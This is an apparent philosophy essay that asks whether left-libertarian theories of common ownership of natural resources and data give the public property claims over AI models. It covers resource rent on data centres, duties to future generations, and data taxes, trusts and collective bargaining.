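Even if the public owned the copper in a data centre outright, and could refuse to let anyone use it, it wouldn't follow that the public owned the model. Steiner and Vallentyne say libertarians assume that a person who owns all the factors of production also owns the product. But here the public owns some copper, the engineers own their labour, and a power company owns the generators. The assumption doesn't settle who owns a product when its factors of production have different owners.

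In a simpler case, Roman lawyers argued over who owns wine that one person makes from another's grapes. The emperor Justinian adopted a compromise in the sixth century. If the product could be turned back into its materials, as a silver cup can, it went to the owner of the materials. Otherwise it went to the maker. Nobody can turn a trained model back into electricity, so under Justinian's rule the developer would probably keep the model.

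In one of Otsuka's examples, a woman weaves clothes out of her own hair. If the state takes half of them, it infringes her self-ownership, because they are made entirely from parts of her body. In another, a farmer buys land on the condition that she give half of her harvest to the needy. The state doesn't wrong her by enforcing this condition, even though she grew the crop herself. Otsuka suggests that a similar condition might apply to everyone who acquires land or other worldly resources. An AI developer is much more like the farmer than the weaver, since it can't make anything without chips and electricity. It can't object to every condition on its product merely because its engineers worked hard.

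The farmer's promise is about sharing, but the same reasoning would apply to a promise about safety. If the public sold a valley on the condition that nobody train a model there without passing certain tests, it could enforce the condition without infringing the developer's rights. But the developer must have acquired the valley on those terms. Otsuka defends the general condition that others be able to acquire an equally good share, which a developer can meet while skipping the tests.

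Gildea, in *The Proper Meaning of Private Property*, comes closer to putting a condition on use. He imagines that Jeremy wants to build a computer but needs more metal than his equal share contains. Gildea is willing to let him have the extra metal because this might benefit the worst off, but says he should use it only in whatever way benefits them most. Gildea calls this "a loan from the community to the productive with strings attached", and Jeremy wouldn't have the usual rights to manage the metal, sell it or leave it to his children.

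A developer that held far more than its share of metal on these terms could hardly risk the lives of the worst off. But Gildea isn't a libertarian, and Vallentyne would just charge Jeremy for the excess. The terms also apply only to the metal beyond the developer's share. A developer with a thousand chips and a fair share of a hundred could train the dangerous model on those hundred and run something harmless on the other nine hundred.

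The public can attach conditions, but a model is easier to move than a harvest. While the model runs in the valley, whoever controls the land and the power can switch it off. Once someone has copied it to a machine in another country, the valley's owners can no longer stop it by withholding land or power. They may still have a complaint against the developer for breaking its promise, but they have no control over the copy.

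### People who do not exist yet

A ruined world would be worst for the people who had to grow up in it, but it isn't clear that they have any claim against us now. Steiner holds the will theory of rights, also called the choice theory. On this theory a right protects its holder's choices, such as whether to enforce a duty or waive it, so only beings who can choose have rights, and people who don't exist yet can't choose.

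Steiner and Vallentyne use a time bomb to test whether an act can wrong someone who does not yet exist. Suppose someone sets a bomb today that is certain to kill a woman who will come into existence tomorrow, already an adult. She has no rights when the bomb is set, but she has a right not to be killed when it goes off. They think the bomber has arguably wronged her, but leave the matter unresolved. A developer that released a slow-acting danger would be in the same position as the bomber.

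Vallentyne prefers a mixed theory, on which rights protect choices first, but also the interests of people who haven't made a choice. People who will definitely exist have interests, so they can have rights, including a right to a fair share. In the joint paper's example, ten people have resources worth 90 when twenty more arrive, so each person's fair share falls from 9 to 3. If the first ten had earlier taken a 10% risk of ruining all the resources, the expected value of the newcomers' combined share would have fallen from 60 to 54.

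Extinction is different, though. Steiner and Vallentyne say that we don't wrong a possible person by failing to bring her into existence, because someone who never exists never has any rights. If so, a model that killed everyone would violate no future person's rights, while one that poisoned the soil and left a few survivors would wrong their descendants for centuries. Many people fear extinction mainly because it would prevent all later generations from living. That may be a good reason to fear it, but on this view it can't support a property claim.

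The living owe more under Otsuka's view than under the choice theory. In a passage that Steiner and Vallentyne quote, he says that the members of each generation must ensure that resources at least as valuable as those they acquired become unowned again when they die. He calls this a "lifetime leasehold". Gildea explains that an owner may use a thing for life but may not entirely destroy it, give it away or bequeath it. The first generation could use up everything if it had full ownership, and each share would be infinitely small if we divided the world equally among everyone who will ever live, with no limit on their number.

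Otsuka would need to say which risks a good tenant may take, and the lease analogy doesn't settle that. A tenant who runs a 1% risk of burning the house down has not ensured that the next tenant will have a house, so Otsuka's rule seems much stricter about AI than a charge for expected loss. But nobody can literally ensure what will happen by the time she dies, and tenants are allowed to take some risks, such as the risk of fire from cooking.

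Steiner and Vallentyne allow a generation to use up more than its share of oil if it leaves enough other things of value, such as factories or better land. They speculate that the knowledge and technology we pass on will leave later generations at least as well off as we are. A developer could argue that a model which cures diseases will benefit later generations more than the copper used to build it would have. This is a good argument if the model works, but if the model kills people or ruins their land, the developer can't count the cures it hoped to find as part of what it leaves behind.

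Gildea objects that Otsuka oversimplifies by imagining generations that arrive and die all at once. In reality they overlap, so a child may be born with a claim to resources while other people's leases still have decades to run. Companies make this worse because they have no natural lifetime. If a lease ends only when its holder dies, a company's lease might never end, and later generations could wait forever for their share.

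## Energy, land and minerals: what is natural and what it is worth

A data centre needs land, water, electricity and chips. Electricity and chips are man-made, but they are made from natural resources such as gas and copper ore, and a left-libertarian can claim a share of what those resources were worth. How much an AI company would owe depends on how much of the price of a chip or a kilowatt-hour comes from the value of the natural resources used to make it.

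### From the ground to the data centre

Gas under a Texas ranch is a natural resource. A driller brings it up, a processing plant cleans it, and a power company burns it to turn a turbine. The turbine and the electricity are both artifacts. Uranium takes more work, because factories usually have to enrich it and pack it into fuel rods before it can boil water.

Sunlight and wind are natural resources too, but nobody sells them directly. Their value is reflected in the price of land. A solar company will pay more for a plot in the desert than for a similar plot in a cloudy region, and the difference is roughly the value of the extra sunlight.

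Cooling water may come straight from a river, or from the mains after a utility has filtered and pumped it. Either way, some of it evaporates, which leaves less for people downstream. A gas-fired power station also uses the air to dispose of its carbon dioxide. Since air is a natural resource, a left-libertarian should count this use even where power companies pay nothing for it.

Chips begin as quartz, and the servers that hold them also contain copper, tin and a little gold. A furnace turns the quartz into silicon, a chemical plant purifies it, and another factory melts it and grows a single large crystal. Workers slice the crystal into wafers, and a chipmaker builds billions of transistors on each one. Every step adds labour and machinery, so the natural material makes up less and less of the price.

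An empty field is natural, but if cleared farmland is an artifact, so is a levelled site with drains and an access road. Exactly when ore or land stops being natural is debatable, but little depends on the answer, because the equal-share formula charges for what a resource would fetch in its unimproved state. The copper in a transformer, for example, counts for what the ore was worth in the ground.

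The value of a location is harder to classify as natural. A field beside a high-voltage line sells for more than an identical field fifty miles away, although nobody has improved either one. The extra value comes from the line, which somebody else built. Henry George would have taxed that value anyway, because the field's owner did nothing to create it. The customers who paid for the line might reply that they have a better claim to that value than humanity does.

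### Whether a buyer inherits the debt

A developer paid the full market price for its power, but it paid a utility, which paid a driller, who paid a rancher, and perhaps none of them ever paid the public. Under Vallentyne's fair-share condition, owners must keep paying what they owe. He doesn't say what this means for someone who buys from an owner who is behind on these payments, so the answers here extend his view.

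Land is the easiest case because it still exists after the sale. If the buyer now holds more than her share, she owes for the excess from that day on, whatever the previous owner did. It is harder to decide who owes the seller's unpaid debt. In much of the United States, unpaid property tax stays with the land, so a buyer who doesn't check for it can lose her plot over a previous owner's bill. A left-libertarian could treat the debt to the public the same way.

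That might be unfair to the buyer. Suppose a field is worth 8 a year to whoever holds it, and the interest rate is 8%, so it sells for 100. If everyone expected the public to collect the 8 each year, the field would sell for almost nothing, and the seller would bear the loss. But if the buyer pays 100 and the public starts collecting afterwards, she has in effect paid for the field twice, while the seller keeps the 100. The public could try to recover the money from the seller, but he may have died or spent it.

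Gas is different because the power company burns it, so nobody holds it afterwards. Vallentyne's condition covers using things up as well as owning them, so somebody owes for the gas. It could be the rancher who sold it, the company that burned it or the developer whose machines used the power. If each of them owed the full amount, the public would collect three times for the same gas.

Under the common law, someone who innocently buys a stolen car usually has to give it back, but a shopkeeper who innocently accepts a stolen banknote may keep it, because trade would be impossible if everyone had to trace every note. Electricity is more like the banknote, because nobody can tell whose gas produced which electricity. The developer's position is even better than the shopkeeper's, because the rancher stole nothing. Under a liability rule, the rancher was free to take the gas and only owed money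 for it.

It would therefore make sense for the public to charge the rancher at the well. But this may disappoint people who hope a resource charge would slow AI down. According to an argument that goes back to the economist David Ricardo, the owner bears a tax on pure rent. The rancher already charges as much as buyers will pay, and he would still rather sell the gas than leave it underground as long as the tax leaves him something, so the developer's power bill would hardly change.

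The copper in a chip survives inside the machine, so the developer still holds some of the original resource. Steiner argues that a title to a thing is only as good as the titles to its materials. If so, the developer would not fully own its servers until somebody had paid for the ore. But the same would be true of a hospital and its scanners. The debt is also hard to trace, because a server may contain metal from a dozen countries, only some of which collected royalties on it.

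### Where the money goes

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) breaks down the cost of developing a frontier model, including experiments as well as training. Research staff, including their equity, accounted for 29–49% of the total, computing hardware for 47–64%, and energy for only 2–6%. At those percentages, a model that cost $1 billion to develop would have used $20 million to $60 million of energy.

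More recent accounts don't list energy separately, but they show how much is spent on computing. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent about $9.7 billion in 2025. About 42% went on computing for research and training, 28% on computing to serve customers, and 30% on staff and everything else. These figures are rough because they come from press reports of the company's projections. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's operating expenses reached $17.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in that quarter, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Anthropic has rented much of its computing, and the rental price includes the cost of the landlord's land and power.

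Epoch AI models a typical American data centre whose computers can draw one gigawatt, about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces. In this model, the data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. Once the construction cost is spread over the life of the equipment, the total is $8.5 billion a year. Servers account for 60% of that, and the next largest costs are the building and the networking equipment.

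Electricity costs about $590 million a year, or about 7% of the total annual cost. This estimate uses Epoch AI's assumptions that the computers run at 71% of capacity on average, that the site draws 1.14 units of power for every unit the computers use, and that power costs 8.34 cents a kilowatt-hour. If the site covers 1,000 acres at $250,000 an acre, and the money could earn 8% elsewhere, the land costs $20 million a year, roughly 0.25% of the total.

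### Separating the rent from the price

Most of the electricity bill pays for power stations, wires and the people who look after them. To estimate the natural part, suppose all the power comes from gas, and that a megawatt-hour takes $28 of gas to generate and sells for $83. Suppose a quarter of the gas price is rent, about what a landowner with a good royalty deal might receive. The rent is then $7, or a little over 8% of the electricity price. Rounding this up to 10% gives $59 million a year.

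The mineral estimate assumes that the machines weigh 10,000 tonnes and are made entirely of copper at $12,000 a tonne. That is $120 million of copper, or about $25 million a year if the machines last five years. Real servers contain a lot of cheaper material and only a little gold, and much of the price of copper pays for mining and smelting, so counting the whole sum as rent should leave some room for the gold and for the metal in the building. The water estimate assumes that the site uses three billion litres a year at $2 per thousand litres. All of that is also counted as rent, as is the full price of the land, including any value added by a nearby power line.

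| Input | Price per year | Part assumed to be rent | Rent per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | $590 million | 10% | $59 million |
| Minerals in the equipment | $25 million | 100% | $25 million |
| Land | $20 million | 100% | $20 million |
| Water | $6 million | 100% | $6 million |
| Total | $641 million | | $110 million |

So a data centre that costs $8.5 billion a year would owe about $110 million in rent, or 1.3% of its costs. Shared equally among eight billion people, that is 1.4 cents each. The percentage depends somewhat on how long the computers last. Epoch AI puts the annual cost at about $13 billion if they last three years and $7 billion if they last seven, which would make the rent about 1% or 1.5% of the total.

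Amazon expects to spend $220 billion on capital projects in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Together that is roughly $740 billion, or $92 for every person alive. If all of it went on data centres like Epoch AI's, which it won't, it would pay for about 19 of them, and they would owe $2.1 billion a year in rent, or 27 cents per person. The payment would be 23 cents if construction cost $44 billion per gigawatt, an earlier estimate from *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (Epoch AI, 2025).

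These gross figures don't subtract the fair share that the companies' shareholders are entitled to, or the royalties and property taxes already paid, so the true debt would be smaller.

The weakest assumption is that a tenth of the electricity bill is rent. But even if the whole bill were rent, the 19 data centres would owe only about $12.5 billion a year, or $1.56 per person. The public could also charge for the use of the atmosphere. If a gas plant emits 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour and the charge is $100 a tonne, each data centre would owe another $284 million, more than twice as much as for everything else in the table. With the original assumption about electricity, the total would rise to 96 cents per person. A developer could avoid most of the carbon charge by using solar power, but that would not make its models safer.

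The result is similar for Anthropic's long-term plans. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that the company has committed to spending about $895 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all on computing and infrastructure. If 1.3% of this is resource rent, the public's share is about $12 billion, or $1.45 per person over the whole period. Anyone who wants the public to receive a large part of the wealth from AI will need another argument, because most of what the companies buy is other people's work.

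### The same claim against everyone else

The payment also has very little to do with AI in particular. The US government's 2024 report on data centre energy, discussed in Mytton's *Data center energy and AI in 2025*, projected that data centres of every kind would use between 6.7% and 12% of the country's electricity by 2028. Even at the top of that range, 88% would go to other users, such as homes, hospitals and aluminium smelters. If the public has a claim to the gas used to generate an AI developer's electricity, it has the same claim to the gas used to generate electricity for these other users.

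Within an AI company, the charge would fall mostly on things that nobody considers a threat to humanity, such as energy use. Training the final version of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, used as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year, according to Epoch AI. The public's claim on xAI for that energy is no bigger than its claim on the town.

### When control matters more than price

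A defender of common ownership could accept all these sums and still say that they are beside the point, because a developer with $38 billion of equipment can't use it without somewhere to plug it in. If the public controlled that place, it wouldn't matter that the land was only a quarter of one per cent of the cost.

There is good evidence that power is now scarce in this way. The bank MUFG's *Inflection Point for AI Expansion Has Shifted to Data Center Infrastructure* (2026) describes energy as a tighter constraint on AI than silicon, and mentions construction lead times of 24 months. Sites that Epoch AI tracked in 2025 took between one and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt. Companies will pay a lot to avoid waiting. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic spent $5 billion on computing under short-term contracts. Rijo quotes the company as saying that this computing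 "currently costs significantly more" than what it buys under multi-year deals. If the short-term price were 30% higher than the multi-year price, the premium would be over $1.1 billion for the quarter. On the assumptions above, the resource rent on all of Anthropic's computing in the same quarter was about $130 million.

Whoever collects that extra money benefits mainly from a scarcity of manufactured goods. Grid capacity consists of cables, substations and transformers. Developers who generate their own power instead of using the grid need turbines, which are also manufactured. In 2025 the bottlenecks for chips were in advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and not in raw minerals. A government may have good reasons to control who gets a grid connection, and in some countries it owns the grid, but those reasons don't depend on the idea that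 nature belongs to everyone.

Sites are at least partly natural, so the argument should work better for them. Suppose only one valley has the space, water and nearby power a developer needs, and using it would let the developer open a year earlier and earn an extra $1.5 billion. Several developers bidding against each other might push up the valley's price by nearly that much. Under the equal-share formula, the rent owed would rise with the price and no longer be small. But if ten other valleys were almost as good, the price would stay low, and if the public refused to sell one, the developer would just go to another. So when land is cheap, withholding it usually wouldn't achieve much.

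The exception is when something stops the price from rising. American grid operators mostly allocate connections through queues rather than auctions, so a place near the front may be worth far more than its official fee. High-purity quartz is a better example, because it is natural. Factories that grow silicon crystals melt the silicon in crucibles made of this quartz, and most of the supply comes from mines around one small town, Spruce Pine in North Carolina. The quartz makes up a negligible part of a server's price. If the public owned those mines and could refuse to sell, it would have real power over chipmaking, at least until manufacturers used up their stocks and switched to synthetic quartz. But it would have the same power over phones and solar panels, which depend on the same crucibles.

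Scarcity also affects people who have nothing to do with AI. In *Processing Power*, Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026) modelled American wholesale electricity markets and estimated that existing data centres had already raised prices by 2–6% on average, and by much more in regions with large clusters of them. If the country uses four billion megawatt-hours a year at a wholesale price of around $40 per megawatt-hour, the increase costs buyers $3–10 billion a year. That is more than the $2.1 billion of rent on the 19 data centres, although the estimate in *Processing Power* covers data centres of all kinds. Semafor's *AI data center boom to drive inflation* (2026) also blames demand for chips and energy for rising prices of everything from smartphones to electricity.

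Left-libertarians can argue that when data centres bid up the price of gas, the owners of gas fields grow richer without doing anything, so the public has a claim to its share of the increase. A household whose bills have gone up might get some of its money back. But the public's claim would be only to money. Vallentyne would let a developer that bought up all the power in a region keep using it, provided the developer compensated its neighbours.

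The bottleneck reply therefore shows that control over a scarce resource would be effective, but not that the public has a right to it. Libertarians have reason to be wary of such control. A public that held the only suitable valley would be like the owner of Nozick's desert water hole, whose power over others Nozick wanted to limit. The public might be justified in refusing a developer that was about to endanger everyone, but that justification would come mainly from the danger rather than from its ownership of the valley.

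Even complete control over the power supply would be a clumsy way to stop one dangerous model. At OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, final training runs accounted for less than a quarter of spending on research computing, according to Epoch AI. If the same was true of Anthropic in 2025, when research took about 60% of its computing budget, its final training runs used less than 15% of the total. A developer that lost four fifths of its electricity could shut down its chatbots, cancel its experiments and still finish the run. It would lose most of its customers, which might be enough to make it negotiate. But if it believed the next model would be worth more than all of them, it would switch off the training run last.

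## Whether shared data can be commonly owned

A public that wants a large share of the wealth from AI would do better to claim the training text than natural resources such as copper. Williams argues that most of a model's value comes from its training materials. He cites a study which found that paying people to produce those materials would cost more than everything else that goes into a model, even on assumptions that undervalue the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* by a factor of 400. But people wrote the text, so it isn't a natural resource under the left-libertarian definition.

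### Writers who are still alive

A woman who writes a novel on her own laptop owns everything that went into it, so by the usual libertarian rule she owns the novel. If a company copies it, the complaint is hers alone, because her neighbours have no more claim to the novel than to a chair she had built. Common ownership might even hurt her, because a public that owned all data could license the novel to a developer over her objection.

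Some libertarians, including Kinsella, deny that anyone can own a text, because copying a manuscript doesn't deprive the author of it. If they are right, neither the novelist nor the public has a property claim against the developer.

American courts have so far treated the question as a dispute between companies and particular authors. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued the company for copying their books. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's case summary, *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, the judge compared training to an aspiring writer reading and memorising many books for inspiration. He accepted that Anthropic could scan printed books it had bought, but not download pirated copies and keep them in a central library. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, of which about $101.5 million will go to the authors' lawyers, according to Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors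 Gets Final OK*. The rest is for people with rights in the pirated books, not for the public as an owner.

### Genes, languages and the writings of the dead

Steiner does count one kind of information as a natural resource, the genes on which he would tax parents. He also uses genes to explain why parents don't own their children, if people own what they make and parents make their children. He argues that parents work with genes that no person made, so their labour can't give them a complete title. The rule for natural resources can therefore limit their rights, which end when the child grows up.

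Steiner's argument about genes shows that a natural resource needn't be a physical object. But genes qualify because no person was their original source, whereas a cookbook comes from older cookbooks and ultimately from cooks. Language is more like genes, since nobody designed English, but speakers still made every word of it. So Steiner's argument doesn't support a public claim to writings, and if anything it counts against one.

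Steiner also includes cyberspace locations in a list of what nature covers, along with oil deposits and places where it never rains. He uses "nature" for what comes to us by circumstance and not by choice, so it can include things people built, such as cyberspace. But in his discussion of talent, he doesn't treat something as a circumstance just because the person it affects didn't choose it. A child doesn't choose her music lessons, but her parents do, and he concludes that the lessons are a product of choice. By the same reasoning, an old forum post is a product of its writer's choice, even for a child born today, who had no say in it.

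The writings of the dead are a more promising candidate for common ownership. Steiner and Vallentyne both believe that dead people have no rights, and therefore that nobody has a right to bequeath property. They also count abandoned artifacts, such as the estate of a monk who gives up all earthly possessions, as natural resources, and think that everyone has some kind of equal claim to artifacts left by earlier generations. They don't discuss literature, but if an author still owns her books when she dies and can't bequeath them, the books presumably come to belong to everyone.

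That would change copyright law a great deal. Copyright in Europe and the United States generally lasts 70 years after the author's death, so the heirs of a novelist who died in 2000 can charge for her work until the end of 2070. On this view, the public's claim would have begun in 2000. She could have prevented this by giving her children the rights while she was alive, since Steiner and Vallentyne would at most tax such gifts.

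However, the dead wrote only a small part of what companies train AI on. Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar mention in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) that Project Gutenberg, an online library of mostly old books, has over 60,000 works. If they average 80,000 words each, that is about 5 billion words. According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic replies that it needed essentially all public web text* (2026), Anthropic told a court in September 2026 that it had gathered hundreds of billions of words. The old books would be a few per cent of that at most. Authors who died more recently would add to this share, but most of the web dates from the past thirty years, and most of the people who wrote it are still alive.

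The public could try to claim living authors' work indirectly. A novelist uses words, plots and ideas that dead people left behind, so on Steiner's view her title to the novel might depend on the titles to those materials. But by the same reasoning, anyone who has ever written a letter owes the public something, and it is hard to see how large that debt could be.

### When copying leaves the original in place

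The equal-share formula charges people what a resource would fetch in a competitive market. If Ruth fences off a field, nobody else can plough it, so other farmers will bid for it. Even drinking from Locke's river leaves slightly less water in it. But if a company copies *Middlemarch*, everyone else still has the book. Nobody needs to outbid the company, so the competitive price is zero and the company owes nothing. Economists call such goods non-rival.

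Steiner argues that owners owe others compensation for excluding them. A program that copies Wikipedia excludes nobody, so by this reasoning, too, its owners owe nothing for the copying. Williams regards AI as theft on an enormous scale but concedes that, in a limited view, it leaves the existing commons untouched.

One reply is that a collection of texts needs looking after. Garrido-Merchán (2026) argues in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* that although copying a dataset doesn't diminish it, people compete for the labour and equipment needed to host, document and maintain it. Williams describes the strain on volunteers. People send open-source software projects large amounts of machine-written code, and Wikipedia has banned nearly all contributions written with language models because so many were unacceptable. These burdens are real, but the volunteers own their time and the Wikimedia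 Foundation owns its servers, so most of the complaint is theirs rather than humanity's.

The public could also lose future writings. Chan and colleagues worry that people who get answers from a model will stop visiting the websites those answers came from, and that the sites will lose advertising revenue and perhaps contributors. Suppose a programming forum gains 100,000 good answers a year until a model is trained on them, and only 20,000 a year afterwards. The old answers remain, but a beginner has fewer answers than she would have had. It isn't clear that anyone has wronged her, though, since she would have had no complaint if the forum's members had left for another hobby. AI companies also give something back, as Williams acknowledges when mentioning recent mathematical results, and a left-libertarian would have to count that in their favour.

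Closed archives raise a problem much closer to the one Locke's proviso was meant to prevent. AI companies copied much of the web when it was open. *AI automation is enclosure* (Vipra, 2025) notes that Reddit and Twitter have since restricted such copying. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) describes developers turning to private sources, in deals worth tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. A new company must therefore pay for what the first ones took for free, which looks like a failure to leave enough and as good for others. Still, the websites imposed the restrictions, even if they did so in response to the copying. The case against a developer would be clearer if it bought the sole right to train on an archive, such as a collection of dead people's letters. It would then be keeping others out, and the public could charge it as it would charge Ruth for a field.

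People may also come to depend on private models to use what they supposedly share. Steiner and Vallentyne discuss Mack's example of people who form a ring around someone without touching her. They claim no land, but she can't leave without pushing through their bodies, which their self-ownership forbids. All three philosophers think some rule must limit what the people in the ring may do. If machines wrote scientific papers at least 100,000 times faster than humans do, a possibility Williams considers, anyone could read the papers for free, but nobody could find anything in them without an AI. The company that owned the AI could charge whatever it liked.

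This is the best answer to the non-rivalry objection, because it doesn't matter who wrote the papers or whether the originals are still there. But it works only if researchers have no alternative to one company's terms. Williams points out that AI companies reuse the same basic collections of public text, such as Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. A researcher who dislikes one company's terms can go to another, as long as another exists. If only one company could afford to run a good enough model, researchers would lack an alternative because of its computers, so the complaint would be about those and not the data.

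### A tax that rises with use

In *Big Data Justice* (2021), Spiekermann, Slavny and colleagues reject the argument that public data should be free because use doesn't deplete it. They object that free use promotes unwanted inequality, and that the people who contributed the data could not have anticipated that companies would train AI on it. They conclude that charging for extensive use is "pro tanto" permissible, meaning that there is a good reason for it which other considerations might outweigh.

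Imagine a library whose books never wear out. Most members borrow one book a month, but one member has a machine that reads every book in a night and earns her a billion dollars. She leaves all the books on the shelves, but the rule that everyone may read for free benefits her far more than anyone else because only she has the machine.

Spiekermann and colleagues propose a progressive data use tax to counter this inequality. A progressive income tax takes a larger share of higher incomes, and a data tax can similarly charge a higher rate as use increases. For example, a country might exempt the first 10 billion words, charge $1 per million words up to 100 billion, and charge $10 per million after that. A university laboratory that used 8 billion words would pay nothing, and a start-up that used 50 billion would pay $40,000. A developer that used a trillion words, 20 times as many as the start-up,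 would pay $9.09 million, over 200 times as much tax.

At those rates, the tax would be negligible for a company that spends billions of dollars a year, so a government that cared about inequality would have to charge much more. It would also have to decide what to measure. Under a tax on words, a developer that learns more from less text would pay less, even though it may be making the most money and may also be training the most dangerous model.

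Furendal gives a good example of data that people contributed without anticipating how companies would use it. The website Stack Overflow has collected programmers' questions and answers since 2008. It banned answers written by AI, then sold AI developers access to the collection. When contributors complained, it referred them to a clause in its terms of service under which their answers belonged to the company. Furendal thinks the contributors could reasonably reply that they had agreed to the terms without the information they needed.

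Surprise doesn't seem to be enough for a complaint, though. Historians learn a lot from medieval tax rolls, a use no medieval clerk could have foreseen. Surprise matters more when the new use harms the contributors, as when a programmer's answers help train a system that replaces her. The objection also weakens over time. Someone who posts a recipe in 2026 can guess that a company will train on it, although she may have nowhere else to post it.

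Neither objection depends on the idea that data belongs to everyone, so Spiekermann and colleagues don't have to show that writings are natural resources. But their case then rests on fairness, like the case for many other taxes, and it supports paying the public without giving it a right to refuse.

### Vipra's version of ground rent

Vipra is concerned more with people's ability to earn a living by thinking than with text. She argues that AI encloses this ability, which she calls "economically relevant intellectual capacity". When English landowners enclosed the land, many of the labourers they cut off from it went to work in factories. But she fears that people who lose intellectual work to AI will have nothing left to sell.

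Vipra thinks that AI companies owe people compensation for much the same reason that Paine thought landowners did. She proposes a data tax to fund a universal basic income, which people would receive as a right. Since data is easy to move across borders, she suggests that governments might tax data centres instead. She assumes for the sake of argument that the companies' claims about what AI can do are true, which was a bolder assumption when she wrote the article in 2024 than it is now.

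Her argument avoids the non-rivalry objection, because a translator can lose income even while every book and dictionary remains available. It also covers people who contributed no data. A bookkeeper who never posted anything online may lose as much as a journalist whose articles a company used.

Hedges and ditches kept commoners' cows off enclosed fields, but nobody stops a translator from translating when her customers choose something cheaper. Candle makers also lost customers to gas and electric light, and few people think the lighting companies enclosed anything. Vipra can answer that candle makers could find other work, and that the people she has in mind could not.

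It is also odd to call people's intellects a commons. Vipra defines a commons broadly, as a resource that groups use or govern through agreed institutions, and says that intellectual capacity became one only when AI made it possible to enclose. A left-libertarian can't easily accept this, because self-ownership includes owning one's mind. If the ability to earn money by thinking belonged to everyone, a lawyer would presumably owe rent for using it too.

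Vipra quotes a principle of Paine's that may support her conclusion better than the comparison with enclosure does. Paine thought that nobody born into civilisation should be worse off than if she had been born before it began. Applying this to AI would mean comparing a person's life with the one she would have had without AI. Suppose the bookkeeper used to earn $40,000 a year and can now earn only $15,000, while cheaper goods and better medicine are worth $5,000 a year to her. She is $20,000 a year worse off. If millions of people lost that much, the compensation would far exceed the rent on copper. But if AI eventually made her life better overall, she would be owed nothing under this principle, however rich the companies became.

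### Worthless alone and valuable together

Furendal doubts that the people who supply data can expect much for it individually. He allows for exceptions such as Greg Rutkowski, a digital artist who uploaded fantasy pictures with detailed descriptions. Image generators learned to imitate his style, and he could reasonably ask for a licence fee. But data about most individuals is "practically worthless" and becomes valuable only as part of a very large collection. Anthropic made a similar point when music publishers sued it over song lyrics, arguing, according to PayAuthors, that lyrics were a tiny fraction of the text it had collected.

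Suppose ten million people have each written 50,000 words, and a company trains a model on all 500 billion words. If it set aside $1 billion for the writers and divided the money by word count, each would get $100. If it instead paid each writer for the difference her own words made, she would get nothing, because a model trained without them would be just as good. But the company would have no model if all ten million writers refused to let it use their words.

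The whole collection's value is a little like that of a plot in the middle of London, which comes mostly from the people around it. George would have taxed the plot for the public's benefit, and someone could argue for taxing the collection for the same reason. An AI developer might answer that London was already there, while somebody had to gather and clean the text. That is partly true, although Common Crawl did some of the gathering and gives the results away.

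Within months of founding the company, Anthropic's leaders considered paying data producers. RadicalxChange's *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* (2026) describes an internal memo from the summer of 2021, "An Economic Model for Compensating Data Producers", which became public as an exhibit in the *Bartz* case. Its author warned that large companies were training models on many people's labour, keeping the profits, and in the long run making that labour obsolete. The author proposed treating a trained model as a kind of company and giving data producers equity in it in proportion to their contributions.

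It isn't clear who wrote the memo. RadicalxChange's *Anthropic's Unsealed Memo Validates Data Dignity* (March 2026) credited it to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. RadicalxChange, which campaigns for new forms of ownership, later said the author was unknown, but that Amodei and two colleagues had written notes in the margins. In one note, Amodei suggested that companies might end up with such an arrangement anyway, though not without "hatred, threats, and mutual acrimony".

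According to RadicalxChange, no AI company has built or publicly proposed such a scheme. A company that paid its data producers would have to compete with others that trained on the same material for free. RadicalxChange wants Congress to let writers and artists bargain together without breaking antitrust law, as it let farmers do in 1922. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) makes a similar case. Separate deals have done little for creators. In *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026) analysed 73 public data deals and found that most of the value went to the companies that aggregate data, while creators' documented royalties rounded to zero.

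If the ten million writers bargained together, they could refuse to supply the text unless the developer accepted their terms, including terms about safety. This would give the writers, but not the public, something like a veto. A rice farmer in Laos who has never posted anything would have no vote and, under the memo's formula, no equity, although the model might endanger him as much as anyone.

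### A public data trust

Chan and colleagues propose a national trust that would bargain on behalf of the public as a whole. It would collect training data by copying the web, obtaining users' data from technology companies and working with the people who rate models' answers. A board of trustees would manage the data for the public, and commercial developers would need a licence from the trust to train on it.

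The licence would turn a claim over data into control over AI. In return for the data, the trust could demand a share of the developer's revenue, regular audits and limits on how customers access the finished model. Chan and colleagues want the audits and limits mainly to keep low-quality text off the internet, but a trust could also insist on tests for dangerous abilities. Free software already uses a similar arrangement in the GNU General Public License, which Williams describes as letting anyone use and change a program on condition that they release derivative works under the same licence. Such a condition covers the later product as well as the raw material, whereas a past owner of copper can't set terms for what is made from it.

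Garrido-Merchán would class a trust like this as "commons-governed" AI, his term for arrangements in which the people who produce and depend on data, computing power or models govern them collectively. He relies on Elinor Ostrom's studies of fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that communities had long managed successfully. These commons tended to have clear boundaries and to let most of the people affected by the rules take part in changing them. The public web had no such boundaries when AI companies began copying it, so it was closer to a resource open to anyone than to a managed commons. The trust would supply the boundaries, but it is less certain that ordinary people would have much say in its rules, since the trustees would make the decisions.

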